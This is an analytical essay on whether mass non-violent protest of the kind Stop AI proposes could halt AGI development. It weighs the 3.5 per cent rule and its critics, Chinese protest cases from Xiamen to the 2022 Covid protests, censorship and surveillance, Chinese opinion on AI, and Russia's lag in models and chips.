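*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds that disarmament advocates with foreign ties had considerable influence on Soviet testing policy in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to campaign but less effective at getting their policies adopted. Velikhov needed to persuade only a few people at the top, and American instruments were in place within weeks of his doing so. But those few people could also take back what they had granted, as they did in February 1987. The Kazakh movement had to win over far more people, and its result was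 harder to reverse.

The movement also achieved less than it aimed for. Suleimenov targeted testing because it came between making weapons and using them, so a ban would also sharply reduce research and production. Limits on AI training rest on similar reasoning. But both countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the United States replaced full explosions with experiments too small to start a chain reaction. The Soviet military also resisted ending the tests. In 1991 it placed another nuclear device at Semipalatinsk, ready for a test, and the device was still there when the Soviet Union broke up.

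## The 3.5 per cent rule applied to China and Russia

The largest rally against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan drew about 0.3 per cent of the republic's people, by the movement's own count, and the tests there stopped that year. Stop AI wants to mobilise more than ten times that share. It takes its target from the 3.5 per cent rule, the observation that almost no government has survived a campaign that mobilised 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. One organiser said in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

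### Where the figure comes from

In 2008, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compared violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of the 323 campaigns were what researchers call maximalist, meaning that they sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The paper reported that 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns had succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

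To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated aim and have a visible effect on the outcome. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book chapter *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* also required the aim to be achieved within a year of the campaign's peak. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation did not count as a full success because the Germans left as a result of the Allied victory.

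Chenoweth worked out the 3.5 per cent figure later and presented it in a 2013 talk. Another political scientist, Mark Lichbach, had suggested in 1995 that 5 per cent of a population could topple a government, and Chenoweth checked this against the campaign data. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, Chenoweth counted the people visibly taking part in a campaign's biggest event, usually a demonstration, so someone who only joined a strike in another month was not included.

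In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth cautions that the figure is a rule of thumb describing past movements. Organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as turnout, and most successful mass non-violent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population joined it at its peak. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* lists Brunei as a second exception. Chenoweth points out that both were small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors.

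Chenoweth also warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once movements deliberately aim for it. Past movements usually reached such numbers after years of organising. A group that gathers the same crowd through social media may have done much less organising.

### How much ten campaigns can show

The First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, mobilised 3.45 per cent of Palestinians in its peak year, and Chenoweth and Stephan classed it as a failure. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* points out that the rule, taken literally, implies that another 2,000 protesters would have ended the Israeli occupation.

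Convergence also ranks the uprising eleventh by size in the data, so only about ten campaigns can have been above the line. Because the line lies just above the largest failed campaign, every campaign above it necessarily succeeded.

Still, a campaign's size, or something that accompanies size, very probably helps it succeed. If each of the ten campaigns had only the average 53 per cent success rate, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 1 in 570. But ten successes out of ten are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent. The turnout figures are also rough, especially for older campaigns.

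It is also unclear how far the crowds caused the victories. People are more willing to march when the police are hesitating and the government looks likely to lose. Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution passed 3.5 per cent in 1989, but by then communist rule was already collapsing in Poland, Hungary and East Germany, and Moscow was not going to send tanks. If 3.5 per cent of China's population marched, the government would probably have been in serious trouble before they did.

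### The missing failures

The finding that non-violence works better than violence is less robust than its fame suggests. Dworschak (2023) reran the book's eight main statistical models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. In three of them, the advantage of non-violence was not statistically significant by itself. In the most detailed model where it was significant, which covered 134 campaigns, adding one failed non-violent campaign was usually enough to make it insignificant.

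The data probably do leave out some failed non-violent campaigns. A failed armed revolt leaves a record of battles and deaths, whereas the police can break up a peaceful movement before anyone abroad has heard of it. Dworschak cites a study by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were non-violent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledged the problem and asked other experts to look for omissions, but experts can find little evidence of a movement that never got started. This matters a great deal for China and Russia, where much of the security services' work is stopping movements early.

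Dworschak concludes only that these data can't show civil resistance to be better than violence, not that it fails. The evidence on turnout is stronger. In the same 134-campaign model, more participants significantly improved a campaign's chances, while a larger national population reduced them by a similar amount (coefficients of 0.39 and −0.46, both on logarithmic scales). Doubling both would leave the chances almost unchanged. This supports measuring turnout as a share of the population, and it means China's size raises the number of protesters needed.

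### Falling success rates since 2010

Non-violent campaigns have become less likely to succeed even as more people have tried them. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 628 violent and non-violent campaigns up to 2019. Of the non-violent campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent had succeeded outright. Their success rate reached 65 per cent in the 1990s, but fell below 34 per cent after 2010, even though 96 new ones began in that decade. The rate for violent campaigns in the same period was 8 per cent.

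Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. Average peak turnout fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers came to rely on demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call, and neglected strikes and other forms of non-cooperation that put more pressure on a government. Online organising also helps the police identify participants. More than half of the non-violent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and governments sometimes plant agents to provoke violence.

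Governments have also learned from one another's mistakes. Chenoweth lists Russia among the regimes that have proved especially resilient, but doubts that resilience explains much, because observers tend to call a regime immovable until it falls and weak afterwards. That caution is fair, but a movement in Russia or China would face a government that has studied the cases in the data, so the average success rate probably overstates the movement's chances.

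### Overthrowing a government and changing a policy

Stop AI applies the rule to a campaign to change policy. It justifies this by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also says that non-violence is twice as effective at winning "high level political demands", a much broader category than the one Chenoweth and Stephan studied.

The data behind the rule leave out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement. Chenoweth writes that thousands of campaigns for labour rights, peace, the environment and other causes fall outside the data, and cautions that the rule may not apply to them. The sociologist Kyle Matthews made the same objection when Extinction Rebellion used the figure. Even among maximalist campaigns, success depends heavily on the goal. Non-violent campaigns often brought down governments between 1900 and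 2006, but none won secession.

Changing a policy should often be easier than changing a government, since leaders can give way and keep their jobs, as the Soviet leadership did over Semipalatinsk. Hong Kong's government withdrew its extradition bill in 2019 after a march that exceeded 3.5 per cent of the city's population even by the police's count, though Beijing then tightened its control over the city. Large protests can also strengthen reformers inside a government. An official already worried about losing control of AI could cite the protests as a reason to slow down.

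But a government can often outlast a protest against a policy. Mass resistance brings down rulers by making a country ungovernable, and people are less likely to risk their jobs and freedom for months over AI than over how they are ruled. A halt to AGI would also have to last. Deposed presidents seldom return to power, but a government that stopped training large models under pressure could secretly resume once the protests ended.

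The Chinese authorities might not recognise the distinction, and would surely treat 49 million protesters as a threat to the state, whatever they were demanding. Even if the movement brought down the government, that by itself wouldn't halt AGI. The new government might want AGI as much as the old one, and in the confusion it might have less control over laboratories, chips and model weights.

### Who would have to defect

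Crowds are supposed to work by disrupting the economy, showing and attracting wider sympathy, and persuading people the government depends on to stop obeying it. Researchers call this last effect defection, and it is the most important of the three in Chenoweth and Stephan's theory.

The Philippines in 1986 is an example. President Ferdinand Marcos declared himself the winner of an election that monitors said he had lost, and his opponent, Cory Aquino, led a rally of two million people. Filipinos then held a general strike, withdrew their money from state-controlled banks and boycotted companies owned by Marcos's friends. Part of the army changed sides, and civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to protect the rebels from troops loyal to Marcos. American helicopters flew Marcos out, and he went into exile in Hawaii.

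Defectors can be civilians as well as soldiers or police. White business owners in South Africa came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government in 2019.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success when the government used violence. About 52 per cent of successful non-violent campaigns had such defections, so nearly half won without them. To the researchers' surprise, non-violent methods did not significantly increase the chance of defection. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since soldiers have good reason to change sides once they expect the government to lose.

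A campaign against AGI would need defections from a much smaller group, since MIRI puts the number of people able to do frontier research at tens of thousands at most. If most of those in China refused to work on it, they could stop a project without 49 million people protesting. They would have to refuse together, because a company can replace a few who resign. They are well paid, and many want to build AGI. A strike would be most effective early, before AI systems take over much of the research.

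A strike in China's chip factories would leave every installed chip running, so it would do little to stop a project that was already close to AGI. It could delay a slower project, by more than two years in Gan's model if China's compute stopped growing altogether. Companies that rent out data centres could stop a training run much faster, but they would lose customers, and in a crisis the state could take over their buildings.

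Police and soldiers could help a campaign by refusing to arrest or shoot protesters, as in the classic cases. And if the government promised to halt AGI development but continued in secret, someone inside the security services might be the only person able to reveal it, much as Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme. One such defector could help more than a large march, but no campaign could count on one.

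### Forty-nine million people

The table below applies the rule to current populations. Its fourth row uses the average peak turnout since 2010, which is a more realistic guide to what a modern movement achieves.

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.4 billion | 144 million | 342 million |
| 3.5 per cent | 49 million | 5 million | 12 million |
| A large recent protest | Probably under 100,000 (2022) | Up to 300,000 (2021) | Nearly 7 million (2025) |
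| 1.3 per cent | 18 million | 1.9 million | 4.4 million |

The American protest is the "No Kings" day of October 2025, which brought out about 2 per cent of the population against President Trump. An earlier one that June drew between 4 and 6 million people. So Americans can get more than halfway to 3.5 per cent in a single day, but they did it against a president whom tens of millions of people had voted against. Protests against AI have drawn hundreds at most. Convergence doubts that reaching 3.5 per cent, or about 12 million people, would automatically achieve anything, even against Trump.

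The Russian figure is the highest turnout estimate that allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny gave for the nationwide protests after his arrest in January 2021. Reaching 5 million would take about 17 times as many protesters.

Nobody has a reliable total for the Chinese protests of November 2022 against pandemic restrictions, which took place in many cities but were mostly small. Even if 100,000 people took part, 3.5 per cent of China's population, or 49 million people, would be 490 times as many. In May 1989 perhaps a million people demonstrated in Beijing, less than 0.1 per cent of China's population at the time.

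These comparisons don't prove that such crowds are impossible. When police break up a protest in two days, it's hard to know how many people would have come on the tenth day. But a foreign group can't treat 49 million people in China as a recruitment target the way Stop AI treats 12 million in the United States.

### How long campaigns take

By Chenoweth's count, the average non-violent campaign has lasted about three years and the average armed one about nine. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) summarises a newer study of 381 maximalist campaigns between 1945 and 2013. In that study, 30 per cent of the non-violent campaigns reached their goals within a year of starting and 51 per cent within three years, compared with 9 and 13 per cent of the violent ones.

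Non-violent campaigns also tend to win early or not at all. The uprisings that removed leaders in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 each took no more than a few months. Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, analysed 250 campaigns and found that a non-violent movement's chances decline over time, because participants drift away and the security forces become less likely to defect.

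This is awkward for a plan that turns to China only after winning in the United States. If China needed five to ten months to catch up with a halted America, most successful campaigns would succeed too late to keep China from taking the lead. They might still be in time to keep it from the most dangerous systems, which it reaches after 24 to 48 months in Gan's model. A Chinese movement that began on the day of the halt and did as well as the average campaign since 1945 would have a chance of between 30 and 51 per cent of winning within 24 months. The real chance is surely much lower, because the data include only campaigns that had already become large, and success rates have since fallen.

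Ilker Kalin, who led the newer study, suggests that activists may do better to wait until they have broad support before protesting visibly, so starting sooner isn't an obvious remedy. In China or Russia, building that support could take years, and it would have to happen before the American halt for the timing to work.

### Why a revolt can come suddenly

Mass resistance in China looks almost hopeless on the numbers so far, as it would have in East Germany in the summer of 1989, shortly before that year's revolutions in Eastern Europe. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran explains why those revolutions came as a surprise by distinguishing what people want privately from what they say in public. Where dissent is dangerous, people who hate the government pretend to support it. Each of them mistakes the others' pretence for real support and expects to resist alone, so the government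 looks far stronger than it is.

In Kuran's model everyone has a threshold, the number of other people who must already be protesting before that person will join. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines a threshold sequence as a list of people arranged from the lowest threshold to the highest. Imagine a country of ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

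The first person protests alone. The second and third would each join only if they saw two protesters, but they see one, so they stay at home, as do the other seven. An observer would take the protester for an eccentric and the other nine for loyal citizens.

Now suppose the second person loses a job or has a bad encounter with the police, and that person's threshold falls from 2 to 1:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

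The second person joins the first. The third sees two protesters and joins, which brings in the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Only the last person, who would need to see ten others, stays at home. One person's slight change of mind turns a protest of one into a protest of nine, although the average threshold falls only from 4.7 to 4.6.

The amount of discontent is a poor guide to whether this will happen. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, each would join as soon as one other person protested, but nobody would start. That country would look calm despite being far angrier than either of the others. A survey wouldn't reliably reveal the difference, because people who hide their views from their neighbours will hide them from a pollster too. They may not know their own thresholds until they see a crowd in the street.

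The example also shows why early arrests are so effective. If the police in the second country jail the first person before anyone joins, the second person sees no protesters and stays home, and the protest of nine never happens. A foreign group that publicly supported the first person could make the arrest more likely. A campaign could also spend years on the wrong people. In the first country, for example, lowering the sixth person's threshold from 5 to 3 would achieve nothing.

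Under this model, a Chinese movement against AGI could grow from almost nothing in weeks, which is encouraging for Stop AI, but the model can't be used to predict whether or when that would happen. A cascade needs many people who privately oppose AGI, and public silence is equally consistent with fear, indifference and enthusiasm. Eastern Europeans in 1989 had lived for four decades under the governments they turned against. Stop AI says it has "faith" that people in China and Russia want what it wants, but its plan also needs them to act on that wish in the few years between an American halt and a Chinese AGI.

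## Protest in China and why opposition to AI is hard to see there

Protest is more common in China than outsiders tend to assume. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023) recorded 1,080 acts of dissent between June and early December 2022, nearly all of them offline. Property buyers and workers staged more than half. The authorities made some concession in 51 cases, and there was direct evidence of detentions or arrests in 92. Both counts are probably low, since censors remove much of the evidence.

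Three of the Chinese authorities' best-known concessions followed protests against a chemical plant in 2007, a nuclear plant in 2016 and Covid controls in 2022. These cases can show how the authorities give way, but not how often, because the protests are well known for having succeeded.

### Xiamen, 2007

Two companies planned a 10.8 billion yuan plant seven kilometres from Xiamen, a port in the south-eastern province of Fujian. It would make paraxylene (PX), a chemical used in polyester and plastic bottles. In March 2007 Zhao Yufen, a professor at Xiamen University, warned of the danger at the annual session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body. By the end of the session, 105 members of the conference had asked for the plant to be built elsewhere, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. A local journalist and many bloggers took up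 the cause. As censorship in Xiamen tightened, residents turned to Hong Kong newspapers.

Then an anonymous text message compared the plant to an atomic bomb and told people to gather outside the city government building at 8 am on 1 June, wearing yellow ribbons. Lim (2007) reported in *Thousands Protest Against S.China Chemical Plant* that residents claimed to have sent nearly a million such messages and that the government began blocking them. The city suspended the project on 30 May, but people marched anyway. Estimates of the crowd range from about 10,000 to Human Rights in China's (2007) figure of more than 20,000. The marchers, who had no obvious leaders, sang the national anthem and chanted against violence. The police sometimes blocked their way and sometimes stood aside. The database records no violence by either side.

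In December more than 90 per cent of a local environmental commission voted to move the plant, and in 2008 the province moved it to Gulei, a peninsula about 90 kilometres away. People protested there too, but the authorities suppressed the news, according to Global Voices' *China* (2008). Dialogue Earth's *Govt assurances on PX petchem plants vapourised after latest explosion* reports that officials left "PX" out of the project's new name and enlisted the courts and the party's disciplinary committee to push it through. In 2013 the central government told the officials to share their methods with other cities as best practice. The plant had an explosion that year, and another in 2015 injured 15 people.

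### Lianyungang, 2016

In the summer of 2016, people in Lianyungang, a port north of Shanghai, learned that their city was a leading candidate for a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation planned to build it with French technology for about $15 billion. On 6 August, thousands of people, including families with children, marched through the city centre to demand that the government drop the plan. They returned after work on the following evenings. Nuclear Resister's *Mass protests in China put nuclear reprocessing plans on hold* (2016) puts the crowd on the fourth day at 10,000 or more. State media ignored the protests, so people organised and spread the news on social media.

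The police response was much harsher than in Xiamen. Special police units injured dozens of people over the first weekend, according to Sixth Tone's *Anti-nuclear Waste Protest Turns Violent in Lianyungang*. The authorities reportedly detained about a dozen people, and police also held a man they accused of encouraging support for a strike by city workers. Chinascope's *Thousands of Chinese Continue Demonstrating against a Proposed Nuclear Waste Plant* reports that the city's police reminded residents that the plant was an established national project and asked them to trust the government and the party.

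On 10 August the city suspended its preliminary work on the site. It called the suspension temporary, and residents told reporters they didn't believe it, according to Radio Free Asia's *Faced With Protests, China Vows to Halt Planned Nuclear Waste Plant* (2016). WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, pointed out that a city could not cancel a national project by itself and five other sites were still under consideration.

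China's reprocessing programme continued. In 2015 it had begun preparing a separate, smaller plant in Gansu, a thinly populated inland province. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Local protests in China against future reprocessing plant* (2016) noted that the project had met no serious local objections. Zhang's *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026) concludes from satellite images that the Gansu plant was running by mid-2025. A second plant of the same size has been built beside it, and a third is under construction. Together, the three plants could process about 600 tonnes of fuel a year, three quarters of what the French-designed plant would have handled.

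### The Covid protests of November 2022

The third case is much closer to what Stop AI would need, because the protests were nationwide and they opposed Xi Jinping's own policy. For nearly three years his government had tried to eliminate Covid through lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed at least ten people in an Urumqi building that had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days. Many people believed the controls had trapped the victims, which officials denied.

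Over the next few days, people held vigils and protests in at least 39 cities and on more than 200 campuses, according to Thornton's *The A4 Movement*. Freedom House counted a minimum of only 23,000 participants across all the protests it recorded over those six months, on any subject. "End the lockdown" was the most common slogan in the 73 protests that Freedom House assigns to the movement. Some people also called for a free press, or for Xi and the Communist Party to step down.

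Many protesters carried blank sheets of A4 paper to represent everything they could not say. When the police warned a Beijing crowd not to call for an end to lockdowns, people began shouting for more lockdowns and more tests. A student in Shanghai told a reporter that Hong Kong protesters' tips had helped, including wearing masks, paying in cash and switching off phones before leaving home.

The police broke up the protests within days, then searched for participants using mobile phone location data, facial recognition cameras and informers. In Shanghai they stopped people in the street to search their phones for forbidden apps. WaiNao's *China's Youthful Idealists* reports that ten people from Beijing were under formal arrest until April 2023. They included an editor, a teacher and a journalist, whom the authorities accused of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", according to Human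 Rights Watch (2023). One woman had not attended but belonged to a chat group with people who had, and the police held her for 37 days. At least one journalist lost her job. In August 2023 the authorities detained a young Uyghur man in Chengdu for a second time, flew him to Xinjiang and accused him of spreading extremist ideology.

On 7 December, less than two weeks after the fire, the government scrapped nearly all its Covid controls. How much credit the protesters deserve is disputed. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, thinks it mattered more that the policy was ruining local governments' finances and could no longer contain the Omicron variant. Xi had already begun to relax the policy on 10 November, soon after a party congress gave him a third term. In Pei's view, the protests turned a gradual exit into an immediate one. Thornton also thinks they affected the timing but were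 not the main cause.

People inside the system gave the protests somewhat more weight. Medical experts had submitted a detailed plan for reopening to the cabinet in March 2022, but it was not acted on for months, according to the Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Ignoring experts, China’s sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023). One state employee said of the protests, "It was the trigger." This fits Pei's account if the leadership was already close to a decision. The reopening was hasty, and researchers at the University of Hong Kong estimated that better vaccination and supplies of antiviral drugs could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths.

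### Could Beijing concede a national AI programme?

In all three cases, people objected to something that affected their own homes, and officials could meet their demand with a single announcement. They mostly presented themselves as loyal citizens, and protesters in both Xiamen and Urumqi sang the national anthem. In Xiamen and in 2022, influential people were already asking for the same change through official channels. The founder of Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had warned Beijing that China could lose its place as the world's factory because of the Covid policy. No such allies appear in the accounts of Lianyungang, where officials also made the vaguest concession.

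Xiamen and Lianyungang are poor models for a campaign against AGI, because local officials could satisfy the protesters by letting the project go elsewhere. Moving a data centre to another province would satisfy people who disliked its noise or water use, but the training would continue. The Chinese system is also used to local disputes. Of the protests Freedom House recorded between June and September 2022, 64 per cent targeted companies, 33 per cent local governments and only 3 per cent the central government. Beijing can side with the public against a company or a local official, but it cannot do so when the complaint is about its own strategy.

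Beijing has pressed ahead with a strategic technology, nuclear power, despite mass opposition. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, more than a million people in Hong Kong, then a British colony, signed a petition against a nuclear power station planned across the border at Daya Bay. They made up nearly a fifth of the population, far above 3.5 per cent. China built the station anyway, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear power in China*. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the signatories lived outside the territory Beijing governed, so they could do little to cause disruption there.

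The end of zero-Covid is the best evidence that a national policy in China can fall. In May 2022 Xi told the party to struggle against anyone who questioned the policy, and seven months later the government dropped it. Even a policy with the leader's full authority is evidently negotiable. But by the time it ended, zero-Covid was damaging the economy and failing to stop the virus, whereas Beijing expects AI to bring economic growth and military strength. Since 2017 it has had a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

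A Chinese halt under public pressure would probably require leaders who already had doubts, either because of a serious accident or because their own experts had told them that the systems being built could not be controlled. Protests might then hurry the decision, as they did with the end of the Covid controls in 2022. The public would also find it harder to check a halt than the end of those controls, when everyone could see the testing booths disappear.

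### How the state keeps protests from growing

China has had a law on demonstrations since October 1989, a few months after the army crushed the democracy movement in Beijing. Citizens can apply for a permit, but according to Human Rights in China the police never grant one, so almost any march is illegal and the authorities can decide later whom to punish.

The Chinese authorities are usually harder on people who keep organising than on people who protest once. Wu Lihong, a farmer, had campaigned for years against the pollution of Lake Tai, and in 2005 a provincial agency nominated him as one of China's ten leading environmentalists. Police arrested him in April 2007, a few weeks before an algal bloom in the lake cut off the water supply to the city of Wuxi.

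Since Xi took power in 2012, his government has closed down or crushed many independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. This probably helps to explain why the 2022 protests ended so quickly. Thornton cites an activist who saw them as three movements: workers who had lost income, students and middle-class people who were tired of lockdowns, and Chinese students abroad. They had no organisations to hold them together once the police arrived.

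Censorship makes it harder for such people to find one another. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked later which had disappeared. The censors targeted posts about events that could bring people into the streets, including posts that supported the government's side. Posts that harshly criticized the government and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than other posts. In a later experiment, the researchers submitted their own posts to many sites and got similar results.

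Kuran's thresholds explain why a government would censor this way. A person who would join a protest of a thousand has to know that a thousand people are already protesting. Angry posts about a policy reveal discontent, which may be useful to the government, but a photograph of a crowd can bring more people out. In November 2022 the internet regulator ordered its highest level of emergency content control. Fake accounts also posted escort advertisements containing the names of protesting cities on Twitter, which China blocks but many Chinese people reach by other means, so that anyone searching for news found the advertisements instead.

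Facial recognition makes it riskier to join a protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched records of unrest across China with government purchasing contracts and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually favours protest was followed by less of it in places where the authorities had already bought more of the technology than in places where they had bought less.

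That evidence is indirect, because an area that buys cameras may also be hiring police officers or paying off complainants. The cameras didn't prevent the protests of 2022, but they helped the police find people afterwards, which may discourage future protests.

In the same study, companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, for private customers as well as for the state. Unrest in China therefore brings business to part of the AI industry, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop AI through protest there. The boost to AGI is probably small, since facial recognition is very different from training frontier models.

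### Approval or fear?

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. At first glance, this counts against Stop AI's plan, which assumes that people in China do not want AGI either.

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Wang (2026) warns against taking such figures at face value. Wang argues that public debate about AI in China is quiet because the state controls it. Censors have removed articles asking the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a proposed national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man dressed as a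 surveillance camera. China has hardly any independent groups left to turn private worries about AI into public pressure, as unions, parents' groups, environmentalists and lawyers do in the United States.

These examples suggest that censorship now reaches further than King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013, since an article about the quality of creative work is not a call to protest. They also show that an open campaign against AI would be dangerous, but not that many people want one. Wang accepts that enthusiasm and pragmatism are part of the explanation, so she doesn't reduce it to a simple choice between control and consent.

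Much of the approval is probably real. Chinese people voluntarily use AI tools that are cheap and useful. Surveys have also repeatedly found more optimism about AI in fast-growing developing countries than in rich ones. Those developing countries include democracies such as India, where censorship can't explain the optimism. People whose lives have improved along with technology may expect that to continue.

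Chinese respondents have also been willing to criticise a technology the state supports. Researchers surveyed people in Lianyungang about nuclear power in August 2008 and again in March and April 2011, just after the Fukushima disaster. The share who agreed that China should use nuclear power fell from 68 per cent to 32 per cent, and opposition to a nuclear plant in their own city rose from 13 per cent to 54 per cent. If people had answered out of fear, their answers would not have changed so much. These surveys predate Xi's rule, and people may be more guarded now, but the results make it hard to dismiss the 69 per cent as pure pretence.

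The figures from Lianyungang also show how quickly a majority can disappear. An accident in another country was enough to end it, although nothing had gone wrong at the local nuclear power station. A disaster involving AI might have a similar effect. Yet the change of opinion did not end nuclear construction, even there. In January 2026 the China National Nuclear Corporation began building another nuclear power station in Lianyungang, according to Enerdata's *China starts building unit 1 at Xuwei nuclear plant Phase I*.

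Even if the KPMG figure is accurate, 31 per cent of respondents did not say that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Among China's roughly 1.1 billion adults, that would be about 340 million people, seven times the 49 million that the 3.5 per cent rule would require. Most of them are surely undecided or only mildly worried, and so have little reason to risk prison. The survey also asked about AI in general, so the answers don't show how many people are glad to have a translation app but horrified by the idea of a machine that nobody can control.

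### Complaints the authorities tolerate

People in China do voice some worries about AI openly. Wang mentions fraud and job losses, which people can discuss most easily when they present them as questions of responsible government. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company had broken the law by dismissing a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. The case was widely discussed as an example of how to balance innovation with protecting workers.

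Taxi drivers in Wuhan also complained openly in the summer of 2024 that robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu were taking their passengers, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit them. Like people in Xiamen and Lianyungang, the drivers had the advantage of a local grievance, a visible cause and a request that a city government could grant. Beijing also restricts some AI products on its own initiative, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent on them. Wang argues that with such rules the state decides when a concern is legitimate, and citizens can't organise to press for more.

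None of the complaints Wang describes is about AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists have warned about it, but they speak as experts with a position in the system, much as Zhao Yufen did in Xiamen, so their warnings aren't evidence of what the public thinks. An ordinary citizen who shared their fear could quote Xi's own warning about a loss of control, an advantage that critics of surveillance lack. Quoting the leader has long been a relatively safe way to criticise policy in China, but it would probably stop being safe once the citizen asked others to meet outside a laboratory.

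Job losses are more likely than fear of extinction to cause mass protest. Workers were already the second-largest group in Freedom House's count, and a driver who has lost his income doesn't need to be persuaded that AI has harmed him. But the remedies would be measures such as compensation, limits on dismissals or fewer driverless taxis. Officials could grant all of these without restricting the training of AI models, though doing so might hurt the factories and services where Beijing most wants to use AI.

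## Russia's AI programme and protest under wartime law

Russia's AI programme is far weaker than China's, although Stop AI's plan treats the two countries alike. Russian developers depend on foreign chips and, to a large extent, on foreign models, so whether Russia could continue developing AI after a halt would depend mostly on what China did. Russians who resisted would face a government that has imprisoned people for saying or writing a few sentences about the war in Ukraine.

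### How far behind Russia is

The leading Russian models are GigaChat, made by Sberbank (Sber), the country's largest bank, and YandexGPT and Alice AI, made by the internet company Yandex. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were six months behind American ones, according to Коммерсантъ's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). He expects the gap to last. In June he had put Russia's lag behind China at six to eight months, according to РИА Новости's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026). By his estimates, if China is three to seven months behind the United States, Russia is 9 to 15 months behind the United States.

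Gref blames the gap almost entirely on a shortage of compute, and he has an interest in doing so because it supports the case for getting Sber more chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes Russian-made AI as years behind the West.

Sber's own test results suggest that Gref is somewhat optimistic. Sber compares *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* with DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests, on which GigaChat averages 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0. The previous GigaChat averaged only 46.2. On a test of using a computer's command line, however, the new model scores 13 and DeepSeek 29. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 by the following spring. Sber knew of V4 when it chose to compare its finished model with V3.2, because it included a smaller V4 model in a separate comparison of base models. The US government's testers put even the larger V4 about eight months behind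 the frontier. GigaChat therefore seems likely to be more than a year behind the best American models, though independent tests of Russian models are scarce.

### How much is foreign

Yandex started its Alice AI language model from open-source weights and then trained it further on its own data, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. Sber says it trains GigaChat itself, but the model's two main methods for handling long texts come from published work, one from DeepSeek and the other from researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

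Russian businesses also use a lot of foreign AI. On Yandex's cloud platform, Yandex models processed only 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen processed 21 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5 per cent. Chinese models are cheap, and sanctions make Western ones hard to pay for. Even the first AI assistant for civil servants on Russia's official software register runs on American open-source tools, as Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности"* reports.

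This dependence worries President Putin. He said at Sber's annual AI conference on 26 November that Russia must not find itself in a position where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". Nobody can switch off downloaded weights, but their developer can stop publishing new ones, and the Russian copy would then go out of date.

### Chips through middlemen

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned exports of advanced chips to it, including foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. Nvidia stopped selling there, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia can't replace them at home. It aims to make chips with 65-nanometre features by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

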